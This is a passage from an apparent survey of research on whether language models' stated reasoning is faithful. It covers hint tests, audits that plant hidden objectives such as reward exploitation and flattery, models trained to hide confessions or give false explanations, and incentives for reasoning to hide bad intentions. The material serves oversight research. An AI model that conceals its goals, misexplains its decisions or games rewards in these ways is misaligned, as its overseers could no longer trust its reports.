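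Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another claimed it came from a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint, then calculated

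faithfulness rate = influenced answers with reasoning that acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The overall rate was 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had no clear relationship with model size. Young also tried a second method, which accepted any response containing certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

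| Source of the wrong answer in the hint | Claude's judgment | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The table omits the sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because a model can mention the professor's opinion and then claim it calculated the answer itself. Such an explanation counts as faithful only if it is enough to mention the cause of the answer without identifying it as the cause.

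Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Moving the wrong answer to the top changed 186 answers, which gives a rough idea of how often a small disturbance can do this. If 186 of the 650 changes in the table's first row were unrelated to the hint, the rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have been updated in between. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general. Both tests show, however, that a reader can't assume the reasoning will mention whatever changed the answer.

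People who see only the final answer learn even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched 10,506 responses that followed a hint for words related to that hint. The words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of responses, and in neither in 11.8%. The omission may not be concealment, because the instructions asked for exactly one choice and a short reply has little room for reasons. Keywords are also a crude measure, since the word "source" counted as a reference to the attached data.

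### Predicting a model from its explanations

A misleading hint is an unusual influence, and a model might explain its ordinary decisions better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Another language model sees the first decision and predicts the second, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

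gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04/0.2, or 20%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even stronger ones. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't work out from the decision.

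However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five models that made the predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A person who read only the first explanation would have learned a rule that the model didn't follow.

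These results are compatible with the hint tests, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the one influence a safety inspector needs to know about.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers plant a hidden goal in a model to test whether investigators can uncover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, trained it to conceal this, and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. One technique from the 2025 experiment is to have the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things that the model has learned to leave out of its own replies.

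Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and people who already know the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an investigator program built on a language model, and gave it 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inserting fake solutions to impossible programming problems. After each investigation, the program made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

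| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automatic auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
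| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the network. Some tools that look inside it helped when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing that behaviour and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the investigator slightly less successful on models with the stronger training.

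Several tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator hardly used some tools, and never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. For instance, the honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. It also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into features that people can often label, found features for competitive programming in the model that faked solutions, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

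The same tool did much better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Its features pointed to AI governance, and successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two prompting tools reached 15 in 16, so looking inside the network helped but wasn't necessary. Much of the gap may be due to this investigator's limits, and a more capable one might learn more from the same evidence. The repair benchmark planned by Rachum and colleagues could have the same problem.

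### When the model's own explanation is false

An investigator with access to a model's network may find only what the model would have revealed if asked. To separate what access adds from what asking reveals, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden decision tree. Each case had ten labelled fields, and each tree used one to four of them. One example is a model that breaks a safety rule when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high.

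Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one based on unrelated fields. An investigator, again a language model, saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted new decisions. The table gives the investigator's accuracy; guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation taught | True explanation taught | False explanation taught |
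|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, reading its explanation worked best. When it didn't, the best tools were gradients, which the earliest saliency maps also used, and relevance patching, which refines the same idea. Both work here because the text divides into ten named fields. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which tries to follow the computation through the network, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that scores from several of the weaker tools depended mainly on which field they described, whether or not the model used that field. Probes can have the same weakness.

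Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Both accuracies are the best any investigator could achieve. Y is the model's decision in a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the list of earlier decisions and V is the model's explanation. I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond X, D and V. If I is 0, the tool can't improve the predictions, even if its output is perfectly faithful. If I is 0.02 (in natural units of information), accuracy improves by at most 10 percentage points.

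Relevance patching had a larger advantage in finding the right fields than in predicting decisions. When no explanation was taught, it scored 78.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, compared with 61.6 for the ten decisions alone. Knowing which inputs matter may be enough to make an auditor suspicious, even if she can't reconstruct the exact rule. But a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions also did well, predicting 77.1% of new decisions without using the network's internals. Its design relied on the fact that the rule was a tree, which no auditor of a real model would know.

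The models in AuditBench and Pando learned their planted behaviours from examples or documents, not from reward. A goal that emerges during reinforcement learning may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to find. Pando's trees are also much simpler than most goals, yet accuracy was only about 57% to 61% for rules with four fields.

### Training on explanations

If a model's reasoning contains a bad plan, developers can look for its cause or train the model not to write such plans. Training the model this way changes how reliable its reasoning is as evidence.

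Suppose the agent in the five-cell row writes a sentence before it moves, and the coin is always in cell 5. An agent that seeks the coin writes "I am going to the coin" 90% of the time, and one that just goes right writes it 30% of the time. If an observer starts with even odds, reading the sentence raises the odds that the agent seeks the coin to 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1. Now suppose the developers add a reward for sentences that mention the coin. Both kinds of agent soon write the sentence 99% of the time, which earns them more reward, but reading it now leaves the observer's odds even. The agent that just goes right collects the full reward, so the reward does not push it toward seeking the coin.

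The audit experiments show that what a model says can differ from what it does in this way. To make their models harder to investigate, Sheshadri and colleagues rewrote responses in which models had confessed, then trained the models on the rewritten versions. Confessions became much rarer, but every model still showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their real rule in more than 95% of test cases, and some of these had learned to give a false rule when explaining themselves. Both groups wanted this result, so their experiments don't show how often it would happen by accident. Davies and Bearman cite research suggesting that it could, because penalising particular content in a model's reasoning encourages the model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

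The case for training on explanations is that they don't stay faithful without it. Young notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards without first being trained on worked examples, mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read. In Chen and colleagues' study, training on outcomes improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off.

Developers could instead reward an explanation for being accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes methods that make the answer depend more on the reasoning, or that favour explanations that let an observer predict the model's behaviour. If the developers sometimes moved the coin, an agent that goes right would earn this second kind of reward by writing "I am going right". It would still have the wrong goal, but people could find that out by reading the sentence. If the coin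 never moved, the reward couldn't favour the true explanation. The same survey warns that these methods train for particular measures of faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to others.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it withholds its models' written reasoning from its automated graders. This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that a grader would score highly, but an indirect incentive may remain. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so patterns that training encourages in one could spread to the other.

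The policy also makes problems slower to fix, because developers can't simply penalise a bad plan when they read one. If a model writes that the checking program tests only three cases, they have to improve the program and train again. This removes the reward for cheating, and developers can still use the reasoning to check whether the repair worked. The check becomes weaker if they keep retraining until the reasoning looks acceptable, since they are then selecting models partly for how they explain themselves.
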